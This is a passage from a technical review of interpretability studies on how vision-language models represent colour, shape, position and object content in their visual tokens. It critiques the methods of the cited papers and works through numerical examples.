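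### Are combinations the sum of their parts?

If "red square" is simply "red" plus "square", the 36 combination vectors should have a regular pattern. Suppose the colours are equally far apart, the shapes are too, and colour is at right angles to shape. If the colour part has twice the squared length of the shape part, the centred vectors have these cosines:

| Pair | Example | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
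| Same colour | red square, red circle | 0.6 |
| Same shape | red square, blue square | 0.2 |
| Nothing in common | red square, blue circle | −0.2 |

Savietto and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which pairs of objects with the same colour, pairs with the same shape and pairs with nothing in common formed three separate groups. Which colour the objects shared made little difference. This held in all three models, so colour and shape seem to be largely separate in the visual tokens.

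The three groups of cosines don't rule out an extra component specific to each combination, such as red squares, though. If that component made up half of each combination's squared length, the cosines in the table would fall to about 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1, but the groups would remain just as distinct. A better measure would be the share of the variance in the averages that a sum of colour and shape explains. The PCA-restricted probes can't measure this share, because the restriction removes most of the variance that the sum doesn't explain.

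The pattern also appeared with every method for finding the vectors, including the original probes that failed to steer the model, so a tidy arrangement does not guarantee that the model uses the directions. Some of the similarity between red objects must come straight from the pixels, because the drawings use exactly the same red every time. Running the same analysis on the pixel values would show how much the model adds.

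Adding colour and shape together has a cost when an image contains several objects:

(red + square) + (blue + circle) = (red + circle) + (blue + square)

A single sum over the whole image can't distinguish these two scenes. This is a version of the binding problem, the difficulty of tracking which properties belong to the same object. Vision-language models have separate tokens for different parts of the image, so they can keep this information, but they could still make binding errors if they mix tokens from different objects while answering.

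### A ring of 100 hues

Six colours are too few to show how the model arranges similar shades, so Savietto and colleagues drew a centred square in each of 100 hues, spaced evenly around the HSV colour wheel, and computed a vector for each hue. When plotted along their first three principal components, the vectors form a closed ring in the same order as the wheel, from red through yellow, green and blue back to red.

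The hues are unevenly spaced. Those that people call "green" lie close together, and in a table of all pairwise cosines, hues with the same name tend to form blocks. The researchers compare this to categorical perception, in which people find two shades with the same name harder to tell apart than two equally different shades with different names.

The paper attributes the uneven spacing of colours to the language model's vocabulary in one place, but leaves the cause open in its conclusion. The more cautious position is better supported. The vectors come from before the language model's first layer, so words could have shaped them only through training. Equal steps around the HSV wheel also don't look equal to people, and steps between greens look especially small. A model could place greens close together because it represents colour roughly as people see it, without any influence from colour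 names.

Some evidence suggests that names matter to how models talk about colour. In *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025), a set of names that the models share, including green, blue, purple, yellow and pink, made up 67.7% of all their answers. But we can't tell from this whether those names affect the visual tokens. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) controls for the geometric distance between colours when measuring how well a model's representations match colour categories, and the ring needs a similar test.

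As two hues move apart around the ring, their similarity drops, reaches its lowest point somewhere beyond 90 degrees and then rises again. On a flat, evenly spaced circle, opposite hues would be the least similar.

A ring that bends into extra dimensions can behave this way. For example, if the curve goes around once in one plane while going around twice in another, the similarity between two hues separated by an angle Δ could be

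similarity = 0.5 cos(Δ) + 0.5 cos(2Δ)

This falls from 1 at 0 degrees to about −0.56 at 105 degrees, then rises to 0 at 180 degrees.

Unlike the similarity between red objects, this rise doesn't come directly from the pixels. Opposite hues on the HSV wheel have red, green and blue values that mirror each other around the same grey, so after centring, their pixel vectors point in exactly opposite directions, with a cosine of −1. The vision encoder or the connector must have created the bend. Savietto and colleagues see it as a possible source of interference between very different colours, but their experiments on errors don't test this separately.

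The ring is very similar in all three models. Their tables of pairwise cosines have correlations of 0.93 between Qwen and InternVL, 0.94 between Qwen and Gemma, and 0.98 between InternVL and Gemma. The researchers take this as a sign of a universal constraint, but any two models that place neighbouring hues close together will correlate highly, even if they differ in the details. Removing the effect of hue distance before comparing the tables would show whether the models also share the crowding and the bend.

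### Searching among similar objects

If overlapping vectors cause confusion, a purple heart should be harder to find among purple stars and blue hearts than among green squares. Savietto and colleagues tested this with images of up to about 40 coloured shapes and questions such as "Is there a purple heart in the image?" The object in the question, called the target, was present half the time. The other objects are called distractors.

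For each image, they took the highest cosine similarity between the target's vector and any distractor's vector. They then grouped the images by this similarity and correlated it with each group's accuracy.

| Model | Correlation when the target is present | Correlation when it is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | −0.90 | −0.83 |
| InternVL2.5 8B | −0.90 | −0.88 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.97 | −0.69 |

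Similar distractors made the models miss targets that were there and report targets that weren't. This is a useful detail, because it rules out one simple explanation. If similar distractors only made a model more inclined to answer "yes", accuracy would have improved when the target was present. (The paper's conclusion gives the strength of these correlations as above 0.83, which leaves out its own figure of −0.69 for Gemma.)

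These correlations compare groups of images, and averaging within each group hides the variation between individual answers, so they look stronger than they would for individual images. For example, if accuracy fell steadily from 95% for the least similar distractors to 75% for the most similar, with images spread evenly between them, the correlation across groups would be close to −1. For individual images, the correlation between similarity and a correct answer would be only about −0.16, and similarity would explain less than 3% of the variation in whether the model is right. The grouped results show that accuracy falls fairly consistently as similarity increases, but not how well similarity predicts individual mistakes.

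It is also unclear whether the vectors predict errors better than a simpler rule, that search is harder when distractors share the target's colour or shape. The 36 vectors fall into three clear groups, so the similarity score mostly reflects whether a distractor shares one of these features. Applying the simpler rule doesn't require looking inside the model. People also find it harder to search for a combination of colour and shape when other objects share one of the two.

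To show that the geometry itself matters, the researchers would need to hold the shared features constant. For example, they could check whether a higher cosine still goes with more errors among images where the closest distractor has the target's colour. If it did, that would be much stronger evidence than the correlations in the table.

### Matching colours

The colour-matching task is a better test because it compares the vectors with a competing explanation. The model receives one image with 4 to 12 coloured squares, each labelled with a letter, and a second with a single colour. It has to give the letter of the square closest in colour to the second image.

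Savietto and colleagues measured the model's confidence as the score of its chosen letter minus the average score of the other letters. If the chosen letter scores 9 and the others score 5, 4 and 3, confidence is 9 − 4 = 5. They applied the same calculation to each colour's cosine similarity to the target colour. If the chosen colour has a similarity of 0.9 and the others have 0.5, 0.1 and 0, it stands out by 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7.

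They then recomputed the measure using distance around the HSV wheel instead of cosines, and checked which version better matched the model's behaviour.

| | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL2.5 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with confidence, concept vectors | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Correlation with confidence, hue distance | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Model's choice predicted, concept vectors | 74.6% | 70.9% | 69.6% |
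| Model's choice predicted, hue distance | 72.3% | 71.6% | 67.1% |

The correlations here are for individual trials, so they don't have the grouping problem. In Qwen, the vectors account for about 71% of the variance in confidence, compared with 44% for hue distance. The vectors are much less useful for predicting which square the model chooses, where they do about as well as hue distance overall and slightly worse in InternVL.

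Hue distance is also a weak baseline. The researchers assume that similarity falls linearly with hue distance, so the step from 0 to 30 degrees counts as much as the step from 150 to 180. A model's confidence probably depends much more on the first step. The vectors' advantage could therefore come mainly from their more realistic curve rather than from the crowding of greens or other named colours. Researchers could test this by replacing each cosine with the average cosine for that hue distance, which would keep the curve but remove the differences between colours. A measure based on how people perceive colour differences would be another fair comparison.

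### Does overlap cause the errors?

The steering experiments and the error correlations support different claims. Steering shows that the colour directions can control the model's answer, because the model usually reports blue when researchers move the tokens from red to blue. It doesn't show that close directions cause the model to confuse two colours, since a model could use both directions and still tell the colours apart.

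The correlations do concern confusion, but they can't show what causes it. Two shades that look alike will have similar vectors, and any system with imperfect information about the image will also have trouble telling them apart. The errors could arise later, for instance when the language model combines information from several tokens. Savietto and colleagues measured only the visual tokens that enter the language model, and note that later representations may explain other failures.

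An experiment could connect the two kinds of evidence by changing the overlap without changing the image. In a scene with an orange heart and no red one, researchers could move the orange heart's tokens towards red, but only so far that the model still calls the heart orange when asked for its colour. If overlap causes errors, the model should report a red heart more often as the tokens get closer to red. Moving the tokens equally far towards blue, or in a direction unrelated to colour, should have much less effect.

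## What appears when all visual tokens are analysed together?

Most of the analyses so far use labels to choose which tokens to average, such as those on a red square or on the object to the left. Another approach is to analyse every token at once, without labels, and then work out what the strongest directions mean. This reveals both object identity and position. It also reveals tokens that are almost the same in every image, and a handful of these can distort an average or a PCA plot.

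### Colour maps of a single image

The simplest version uses the patches of one image and comes from research on stand-alone vision encoders. *SINDER* (2024), a study of faulty patch vectors in the encoder DINOv2, gives the recipe:

1. Run PCA on the image's patch vectors and keep the first three components.
2. Rescale each component to run from 0 to 255.
3. Use a patch's three values as its amounts of red, green and blue.

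Patches with similar vectors get similar colours, so the result looks like a rough, recoloured version of the image. *DINOv2* (2023) ran PCA on the patches of several related images together. The first component separated the main object from the background so well that the paper used it to remove the background. Although the encoder had not been trained to recognise parts, the other components gave matching parts of different objects the same colour, even when the pose or drawing style changed.

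The colours have no inherent meaning. Each component's sign is arbitrary, which gives eight versions of a map, and the three components can be assigned to the three colours in six ways, for a total of 48 combinations. For *DINOv3* (2025), which introduced the encoder's successor, the researchers tried all 48 and published the most visually compelling one. Rescaling each component separately also hides its share of the variance, so a third component with 3% gets the same range of colour as a first component with 40%.

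Colours in these maps tend to change gradually within an object and more sharply at its edges. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked whether the position code alone explains this smoothness. They trained a linear classifier in each of DINOv2's 12 layers to identify which of 256 positions a patch came from. The classifiers were accurate up to about layer 8 and much less accurate after that. The directions they used also shrank to roughly a plane by the final layers, as if the encoder had replaced 256 separate positions with a horizontal and a vertical coordinate.

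In the maps of single images, position mostly matched components three to five, not the two strongest. The map of a rabbit also stayed smooth after Fel and colleagues removed the position directions. They argue that the smoothness must be real structure in the vectors, because PCA is linear and can't create curves of its own.

That is true, but the structure could be very simple. Neighbouring patches usually show the same thing, and attention mixes their content further. If similarity falls steadily with distance, the strongest principal components will be gradual waves across the image, whatever the patches show. Removing the position code wouldn't change this. The researchers also show a map without the position code for only one image, the rabbit.

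The agreement between images is more interesting than the agreement within one, because local similarity within a photo can't explain it. In a single PCA of five photos of snow leopards, the leopards' patches matched across all five.

### Separating position from content

Removing a classifier's directions is one way to take out position. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) uses a simpler one, based on averages. The vector at place p in image x becomes a sum of three parts:

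vector(p, x) = m + position(p) + content(p, x)

Here m is the average over all places and images, and position(p) is the average at place p minus m. Content is what remains of a token's vector after subtracting m and position(p). Suppose the overall average is (4, 0), the average in the top left corner is (4, 2), and one photo has the vector (7, 3) in that corner. The position part is then (0, 2) and the content part is (3, 1).

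The researchers applied this to 5,000 photos and two encoders with nearly the same architecture, DINOv2 and a vision transformer trained to classify images, then ran PCA on the position parts alone. In DINOv2, these parts formed a nearly flat sheet that kept the layout of the image grid in every layer. In the classifier, the sheet had collapsed almost to a line by layer 5. So encoders that begin with similar position information can keep very different amounts of its geometry, depending on how they were trained.

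Probes still predicted a patch's exact position about 20% of the time in the deepest layers of both encoders. This is poor compared with the early layers but far above chance (about 0.5%). It fits the earlier suggestion that an encoder can retain a patch's coarse position even when the exact row and column are no longer readable.

Position can also make layers look more alike than they are. In DINOv2, whole vectors from early and late layers were fairly similar, but their content parts were much less so. Much of the similarity came from a position signal that persisted across layers while the content changed.

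To check the method, the researchers trained linear probes to predict a patch's position from the content part, and the probes did no better than chance. This confirms that they did the subtraction correctly, but not much else. After the subtraction, the average content is zero at every position, and a linear classifier can't tell groups apart when they all have the same average. Position could still affect content in other ways. For example, content might vary more in the middle of the image than at the edges, which a nonlinear probe could detect.

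The position part also contains some image content. Patches at the top of a photo often show sky, so the average for the top row will contain some "sky". Randomly shifting or flipping the photos before averaging would reduce this.

Any set of vectors can be split this way, so the formula doesn't show that position and content add up in the model, which Kang and colleagues assumed in their account of spatial IDs. To test that assumption, researchers would have to move an object around and check whether its content part stays the same.

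### How independent component analysis differs from PCA

PCA's components must be at right angles to each other, but the directions for two properties might not be. This limitation matters more when there are no labels.

Suppose "zebra" adds (1, 0) to a token and "broccoli" adds (0.6, 0.8), and the two concepts are unrelated and equally rare. The first principal component lies halfway between the two directions, so zebra and broccoli tokens both score 0.89 on it. On the second component, zebra tokens score 0.45 and broccoli tokens score −0.45, so neither component represents zebra or broccoli alone.

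Independent component analysis (ICA) adds two steps:

1. Rescale the principal components so that each has the same variance. In the example, this moves zebra to (0.71, 0.71) and broccoli to (0.71, −0.71), which are at right angles.
2. Rotate the axes until the scores on different axes are as statistically independent as possible. Here a rotation of 45 degrees gives one axis on which only zebra tokens score and one on which only broccoli tokens do.

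The second step works because most tokens score about zero on "zebra" and a few score highly. If the scores followed a normal distribution, ICA couldn't distinguish one rotation from another. Because of the rescaling, ICA axes also have no natural order of importance, unlike principal components.

### Object and position axes in three models

Kitano and colleagues applied ICA to visual tokens inside the language models of Qwen3-VL 8B, LLaVA-1.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. They used 740 photos from COCO, ten for each of 74 kinds of object, and gave the models no text. For Qwen3-VL, this produced about 196,000 tokens per layer. They ran ICA on each layer separately, with 740 components, and looked at the 100 tokens that scored highest on each axis.

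An axis counted as object-selective if most of its top 100 tokens showed the same kind of object. It counted as position-selective if those tokens came from nearly the same place, with a standard deviation in their coordinates of less than one token.

The mix of axes changed from layer to layer:

| Model | Object-selective axes | Position-selective axes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | Common in shallow layers, then fall and stay low | Become much more common in deep layers |
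| LLaVA-1.5 7B | Common in shallow layers, fall in the middle, rise again | Fewer, with little change |
| Gemma 3 4B | Common in shallow layers, fall in the middle, rise again | Fewer, with little change |

Some axes also seemed to respond to colour, including two whose top tokens all showed black regions. Kitano and colleagues present these only as examples and didn't count them.

The test for position is stricter than the test for objects. A 3 by 3 block of tokens passes it but a 4 by 4 block doesn't, so the top 100 tokens have to come from about ten or more photos. For objects, a single photo could be enough. If a zebra covers 100 tokens in one photo, an axis that responds only to that photo would count as a zebra axis. The main analysis also had as many components as photos, so each photo could have had its own axis.

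Repeating the analysis on Qwen3-VL with 74 and 265 components again gave more object axes in shallow layers and more position axes in deep ones. Using five different random starting points gave the same trends. These checks make it less likely that the trends depend on having one component per photo, but it would be better to require top tokens from several photos or to test the axes on new photos.

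The middle layers have fewer object axes, but Kitano and colleagues suggest that the information about objects may still be there, spread over more directions so that no single axis captures it. They also stress that they tested nothing causal, so an axis for position may have no effect on what the model writes.

This may be true of the deep position axes in Qwen3-VL. When Enhao Cui and colleagues mirrored the visual tokens' positions in the language model of the smaller Qwen3-VL 4B, only 2% of left–right answers changed. Also, by the deep layers, a model has often copied an object's position to the words that name it. The axes might still help with other tasks, such as drawing boxes. A simple test would be to change a token's score along one of these axes.

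### Tokens that barely depend on the image

Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, estimate that about 40% of the visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5 7B have no meaning specific to the image. They took the tokens after the connector from 10,000 COCO photos, grouped those with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, and compared the groups' averages across photos.

To see what a group of tokens might mean, they used a method they call EmbedLens. It compares a token with every word vector in the language model's input vocabulary and lists the closest ones by cosine similarity. This shows which words the token resembles before the language model changes it.

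They sort the tokens into three types:

- **Dead tokens** make up about 30% of the total. They form one large group whose average has a cosine above 0.98 between photos. EmbedLens matches them to punctuation and fragments of words, and they receive less than 8% of the attention that text pays to the image.
- **Sink tokens** are also nearly the same in every photo. Some are unusually long vectors from the vision encoder. Others attract a lot of attention in the language model from about its third layer onwards.
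- **Alive tokens** are the remaining 60% or so. They differ between photos and lie closer to the word vectors.

The best evidence comes from experiments that delete tokens before they enter the language model. The table shows average scores on four kinds of benchmark, and the last column shows the average of those four scores.

| Tokens removed | General questions | Reading text | Locating objects | Avoiding hallucination | Overall |
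|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7 | 36.9 | 54.0 | 61.1 | 52.7 |
| All sinks | 58.6 | 37.2 | 54.1 | 61.3 | 52.8 |
| All dead tokens | 58.7 | 37.1 | 57.7 | 61.2 | 53.7 |
| As many others as there are dead tokens | 57.2 | 34.3 | 48.5 | 60.2 | 50.1 |

Removing the dead tokens did not hurt performance, and the model got better at locating objects. Removing the same number of other tokens made it worse at everything. But this second removal deleted about two-fifths of the tokens that weren't dead and lowered overall performance by only 2.6 points, so there is a lot of redundancy among the useful tokens too.

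The word matches are much weaker evidence. EmbedLens found the right label at the input for only about 2% of the tokens that lie on a labelled object. A token without a sensible match could easily contain something that the method misses.

The 40% figure also shouldn't be applied to other model families. LLaVA-1.5 13B had nearly the same groups as the 7B version, but Fan and colleagues found none of the large repeated groups in Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 or Qwen3-VL. The dead tokens seem to form in the late layers of LLaVA's CLIP encoder. Studies that average object tokens in Qwen2.5-VL are therefore unlikely to have averages full of dead tokens.

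### Do sinks summarise the image?

Fan and colleagues' claim that sinks are empty conflicts with an earlier study of the same model, *To Sink or Not to Sink* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025), which concluded that the long vectors from the encoder summarise the whole image. Luo and colleagues passed individual tokens through LLaVA-1.5 7B's language model, blocking attention between visual tokens, and recorded which words came out. For 300 photos of cats, these sinks mostly produced words related to cats, while ordinary tokens did so far less often. The model answered questions about the whole scene well when given only the sinks, but it answered questions about local details better without them.

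The two studies also disagree about how much attention these sinks receive. Luo and colleagues found that each sink received about seven times as much attention as an ordinary token, whereas Fan and colleagues report that the language model gives them little attention.

The disagreement about content may be smaller than it looks. Fan and colleagues' main argument is that the average sink vector has a cosine above 0.99 between photos. But suppose each sink has a shared part of length 100 and an image-specific part of length 10, with the specific parts at right angles to each other and to the shared part. The cosine between two photos is then

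100² / (100² + 10²) = 0.99

An image-specific part of length 10 could easily be enough for a language model to recognise a cat. Subtracting the shared part before comparing photos would show whether anything useful is left.

Deleting the sinks did no harm, but this doesn't settle the question either, because other tokens could contain the same summary. Some versions of DINOv2 have register tokens, which don't belong to any patch and take over the role of sinks. Fel and colleagues found hundreds of features that appear only on these tokens, many of them for properties of the whole scene, such as lighting or motion blur. It seems safer to call the dead tokens in LLaVA-1.5 empty than to call the sinks empty.

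### Do visual tokens skip the early layers?

Fan and colleagues also claim that the alive tokens match the language model's middle layers better than they match its input. One reason is that visual tokens are much longer vectors than word vectors, so an early layer's update hardly changes their direction. They therefore trained versions of LLaVA-1.5 7B in which the visual tokens enter at a later layer.

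| Visual tokens enter at | Overall score | Locating objects |
|---|---|---|
| The input, as usual | 52.7 | 54.0 |
| Layer 4 | 53.2 | 56.4 |
| Layer 5 | 53.3 | 56.8 |
| Layer 6 | 52.9 | 56.0 |
| Layer 8 | 51.9 | 52.7 |
| Layer 10 | 51.3 | 52.0 |

The language model has 32 layers, so the best layer for visual tokens to enter was still quite early, and scores began to fall well before the middle. These versions were also trained with this change, so the experiment shows that a model can learn to do without the first few layers of visual processing. The original model may still use them.

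Two more trained versions tested which kind of processing matters. In one, visual tokens could not receive information from each other through attention. In the other, they skipped the feed-forward step, in which each layer processes every token separately. One change lowered the overall score only to 51.4, while the other lowered it to 48.3 and cut the score for locating objects from 54.0 to 37.2. The paper's main table and appendix are inconsistent about which change produced which scores. Either way, the language model's processing of visual tokens matters a lot for locating objects, even if it adds little for general questions.

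Even an alive token doesn't represent only its own patch. In one test, Fan and colleagues drew a digit that fitted inside a single patch, with green around it, and the model called the digit green. Recolouring the digit blue didn't change the answer, but changing the surrounding colour did. This is only one example, but it is a reason for caution in studies that use the tokens on an object to measure its colour.

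### How a few tokens can distort an average

Even a few outliers can cause problems. Luo and colleagues found that most vectors in LLaVA's encoder have a length below 60, while three to five per image are longer than 100. A simple example with similar numbers shows the effect these few long vectors can have.

Suppose an image has 256 tokens. Four are sinks, at (0, 0, 100). Of the 252 ordinary tokens, half are on the left, at (50, −5, 0), and half are on the right, at (50, 5, 0). The second coordinate is the left–right signal we want to find.

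In a PCA of all 256 tokens, the first component separates the four sinks from the rest and accounts for 89% of the variance. The left–right signal comes second, with 11%. A colour map of the first component would show four bright patches on a plain background. Without the sinks, left–right would be the first component and account for all of the variance. Scaling every token to length 1 only reduces the sinks' share to 76%, because they also point in a different direction.

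Direction vectors can suffer as well. Suppose object A is on the left and object B is on the right, with 20 tokens each, and one of A's tokens is a sink. The averages are

A = (47.5, −4.75, 5)
B = (50, 5, 0)

A single sink token rotates A minus B by 30 degrees, from (0, −10, 0) to (−2.5, −9.75, 5). Subtracting one average from the other doesn't cancel the sink's effect, because only one of the objects contains a sink.

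Dead tokens would have a similar effect if they made up, say, 40% of one object's tokens and 20% of the other's, because a fifth of the difference between dead and ordinary tokens would remain in the direction vector.

Researchers can catch most of these problems by plotting token lengths, looking for groups of tokens that repeat across images, and checking whether the result changes when they leave those tokens out. Using the median instead of the mean would also reduce the effect of a few extreme values.

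### How many dimensions do the tokens fill?

Some researchers describe the shape of the whole cloud of tokens rather than looking for particular directions. *MLLM-Microscope* (Mussabayev and Mussabayev, 2026) measures two properties of the cloud, anisotropy and intrinsic dimension.

Anisotropy is the first principal component's share of the variance. It measures how much more the tokens spread out along one direction than along the others. A few outliers can produce a high value. In the example with four sinks, the anisotropy is 0.89, even though 252 of the 256 tokens hardly vary.

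Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways in which a token can change locally. The ring of hues in the earlier colour experiments has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because the only way to move along it is to change the hue, although the ring bends through several principal components. The estimate uses the distances from each token to its nearest neighbour, r₁, and its second nearest, r₂. For points spread evenly in d dimensions, the share of points for which r₂/r₁ is below a value μ is

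F(μ) = 1 − μ^(−d)

Half of the points should therefore have a ratio below 2^(1/d). That is 2 on a line, 1.41 on a flat surface and only 1.04 in 20 dimensions. Fitting the formula to the observed ratios gives d. (The formulas printed in the paper leave out a minus sign and a logarithm.)

Mussabayev and Mussabayev compared LLaVA-NeXT with OmniFusion, which uses the same language model but a more complex connector. OmniFusion's visual tokens had a higher intrinsic dimension in every layer. Their anisotropy was low throughout, while in LLaVA-NeXT it rose towards the middle layers and then fell. The researchers think OmniFusion's connector spreads the information more evenly before it reaches the language model. But the models also differ in their training data and number of visual tokens, so the connector may not be the reason.

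The sample was also only 16 examples from a set of school science questions. These yielded 21,964 visual tokens, but tokens from the same image are far from independent. A token's nearest neighbours will often be in its own image, so the intrinsic dimension may mostly describe the variety within single images. Sixteen examples are also too few to tell whether the differences would hold for ordinary photos.

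The same study reports that each layer transforms the tokens almost linearly. For text, this result was almost inevitable because the study used only 1,563 text tokens with 4,096 numbers each, and a linear map that large can fit so few points almost perfectly, whatever the layer does.

*Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* (Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal, 2026) reports similar measurements in six models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The intrinsic dimension of the visual tokens and a measure of how evenly their variance is spread both levelled off after the first few layers, while the text tokens kept changing.

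The tokens' content can still change while the cloud keeps its shape. Both measures would stay the same if a layer rotated the whole cloud, or if it replaced object information with an equal amount of position information. Kitano and colleagues found something like this replacement in Qwen3-VL, where position axes became more common in the layers with few object axes.

Ghosh and colleagues therefore also tested whether the later changes matter. They replaced the visual tokens at a late layer with the same tokens from an earlier one and let the model continue. In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the captions kept almost exactly the same meaning, however far apart the two layers were. Doing the same with text tokens changed the captions much more. But a caption can keep its meaning even if the model has lost information about exactly where things are, so the test is weak evidence about the position information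 that grows in deep layers.

Removing the visual tokens altogether had a much larger effect. Removing them in the early layers made captions far worse, and captions approached their normal quality only when the tokens stayed until late in the model. The effect on multiple-choice answers was smaller. For longer answers, the models apparently keep using the visual tokens, even in layers that barely change them.

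## Do visual tokens share directions with text?

They seem to share some. Visual tokens and text tokens mostly lie in different parts of the language model's space, but differences between visual tokens sometimes point the same way as the matching differences between words. Both can be true at once, as a small example shows:

cat in an image = (5, 1, 0)
dog in an image = (5, −1, 0)
the word "cat" = (0, 1, 5)
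the word "dog" = (0, −1, 5)

The image and word vectors for "cat" have a cosine of 1/26, or about 0.04. But cat minus dog is (0, 2, 0) for both images and words, so the two differences have a cosine of 1. Evidence that visual tokens lie far from words therefore doesn't show whether they share directions.

### The gap in CLIP-style models

Researchers first described a gap between images and text in models like CLIP, which don't write text. CLIP's training gives matching images and captions similar vectors, but *Mind the Gap* (Liang et al., 2022) showed that the image and caption vectors still form two separate groups. Liang and colleagues called this the modality gap, a modality being a kind of input such as images or text.

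CLIP's training puts little pressure on the gap to close, because a matching pair only has to score higher than mismatched ones. If we ignore the rescaling of vectors to length 1, the score for image x and caption t is x · t. Adding the same vector c to every image gives

(x + c) · t = x · t + c · t

If every caption has the same dot product with c, all the scores change equally and the right caption still wins.

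Image and text vectors can share meaning despite the gap between them. *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces* (Papadimitriou et al., 2025) studied CLIP and three similar models with sparse autoencoders, which describe each vector as a combination of a few features, each with its own direction. Most features were active mainly for images or mainly for text. But many of them were almost at right angles to the directions that separate images from text, and some image features pointed in similar directions to text features with related meanings.

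These results don't automatically carry over to models that answer questions. Such a model is trained to predict the next word and never compares an image vector with a caption vector, so nothing directly requires a visual token covering a cat to resemble the word "cat". But the language model learned from text first, so training favors connector outputs that its layers can already process.

### Visual tokens are much longer vectors

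Length is the clearest difference. Li, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Unseen Bias*, measured the average length of visual tokens after the connector and of the language model's word vectors:

| Model | Visual tokens | Word vectors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39.96 | 1.08 | 37 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 56.88 | 0.86 | 66 |
| KimiVL | 4.78 | 0.85 | 5.6 |
| GLM-4.1V | 4.58 | 0.80 | 5.7 |

The lengths vary a lot within LLaVA-1.5, with a standard deviation of 45.58, probably in part because of its few very long sink tokens.

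Length doesn't affect a cosine, so these figures don't show that the directions differ. Each layer also rescales its input before processing it, so a long token isn't automatically a stronger signal. But the layer then adds its update to the original, unscaled token. If the update has length C and is at right angles to the token h, it turns the token by an angle θ, where

tan θ = C / |h|

With C = 1, a word vector of length 0.86 turns by 49 degrees, while a visual token of length 56.88 turns by 1 degree.

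This calculation assumes that both kinds of token receive updates of equal length, which is only roughly true. Still, Li, Xue and colleagues found that visual tokens changed direction more slowly than text tokens in every model they tested, and that the difference was smaller in models where the two kinds of token were closer in length. They then added a layer to LLaVA-1.5 that shortens visual tokens to the length of word vectors. Scores rose on both image benchmarks and text-only ones such as MMLU. The length gap therefore seems harmful, or at least unnecessary, though the extra layer could have helped training in other ways.

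*LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) found the same slow change in models whose language model had never been trained on images. Visual tokens often kept a cosine similarity above 0.8 with their starting vectors through the middle layers, while text tokens often fell below 0.4 by layer 4. In Qwen2-VL 7B, whose developers trained the language model on images, the cosine similarity for visual tokens eventually dropped from 0.96 to 0.10. Visual tokens with large norms can therefore still change a great deal if training favors the change.

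### What near-zero cosines show

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues compared visual tokens with word vectors in three LLaVA models in *Too Late to Recall* (2025). They took 10,000 visual tokens per model from ImageNet photos and found an average absolute cosine with the word vectors of about 0.06 to 0.08. They conclude that visual tokens lie in a space nearly orthogonal to that of text.

The cosines don't show that visual tokens and text share no directions, since they are five or six times the average of 0.012 for random directions in 4,096 dimensions. But this isn't good evidence of sharing either, because real vectors aren't spread evenly across directions.

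The average cosine is also the wrong measure, because any visual token is unrelated to nearly every word. LLaVA-1.5 has a vocabulary of about 32,000 entries, so if a visual token on a cat had a cosine of 0.9 with "cat", that would raise the token's average by less than 0.00003. Reporting the cosine with the correct word would be more useful, as would comparing the average with the average cosine between pairs of word vectors.

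The paper's main experiments are better evidence of separation, because they test what a model can do with an image. The researchers asked each vision-language model factual questions about things it had correctly identified in a photo, such as the country where a glacier lies. They asked its original language model the same questions with the name in text. LLaVA-1.5 7B answered 19% correctly, compared with 30% for its language model. The gap was much smaller for Qwen2.5-VL 7B (28% against 30%), and there was none for Gemma 3 12B (40% for both).

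Language models retrieve many facts in their early layers, at the words that name the subject. In the LLaVA models, those layers contributed little when the subject appeared in an image. Venhoff and colleagues took questions that the language model had answered correctly but the LLaVA models had not, and copied the outputs of the language model's early feed-forward steps into the LLaVA models. This corrected 35% of the errors, compared with 16% when they copied the outputs to random positions. So in these models, an image of a subject doesn't trigger the same early processing as the subject's name.

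It is less certain that the visual tokens' directions are the cause. The researchers trained probes to find the layer at which the object's identity becomes readable, and in LLaVA this happened only in the middle to late layers. But they applied the probes to the words of the question, so some of the delay may come from moving information from the image to those words.

### Comparing visual tokens with words in context

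A word's vocabulary vector is the same in every sentence. By the middle layers of the language model, the hidden state for "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks" also contains information about the tower and the gold. Visual tokens have already been through a vision encoder that mixes information between patches, so they may resemble words in context more than vocabulary vectors.

LatentLens, the method from Krojer and colleagues, tests this idea:

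1. Run about 3 million short descriptions of image regions through the language model. Store hidden states from eight layers, with at most 20 per vocabulary entry in each layer.
2. Take a visual token from any layer and compute its cosine with all the stored hidden states.
3. List the five closest matches, along with the phrases they came from.

GPT-5 then looked at the image, with a box around the token and its eight neighbours, and judged whether any of the five words fitted. It agreed with human annotators in 84.4% of 1,020 cases.

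The researchers tested 15 models. They built nine themselves by connecting each of three language models to each of three vision encoders and training only the connector. The other six were existing models from the Molmo, LLaVA and Qwen families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The table shows the share of visual tokens with at least one fitting word, averaged over models and layers.

| Method | What it compares visual tokens with | Tokens with a fitting word |
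|---|---|---|
| EmbeddingLens | The language model's input word vectors | 32% |
| LogitLens | The vectors it uses to score output words | 24% |
| LatentLens | Hidden states of words in phrases | 68% |

EmbeddingLens makes essentially the same comparison as EmbedLens, which found few sensible matches in LLaVA. The higher rate for LatentLens suggests that such failures reflect the vocabulary more than the visual tokens.

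Some of the advantage may come from the phrases, though, because they all describe images. Even a poor match is likely to be a word that fits many photos, such as "white" or "tree". The judge also accepted words for related ideas and for things elsewhere in the image, but about two-thirds or more of the fitting words named something visible in the marked region.

Two of the paper's experiments help show how high the score can get without real matches. After only 100 training steps, one model scored 12%, so the choice of phrases doesn't guarantee a high score. But the same kind of model, trained only to say whether an object was at the top or bottom of the image, scored 38%. The words that counted as fitting were mostly a few generic ones, such as "upper" and "background". The fully trained captioning model scored 72%, well above both figures, but the generic words suggest that 12% is too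 low a baseline.

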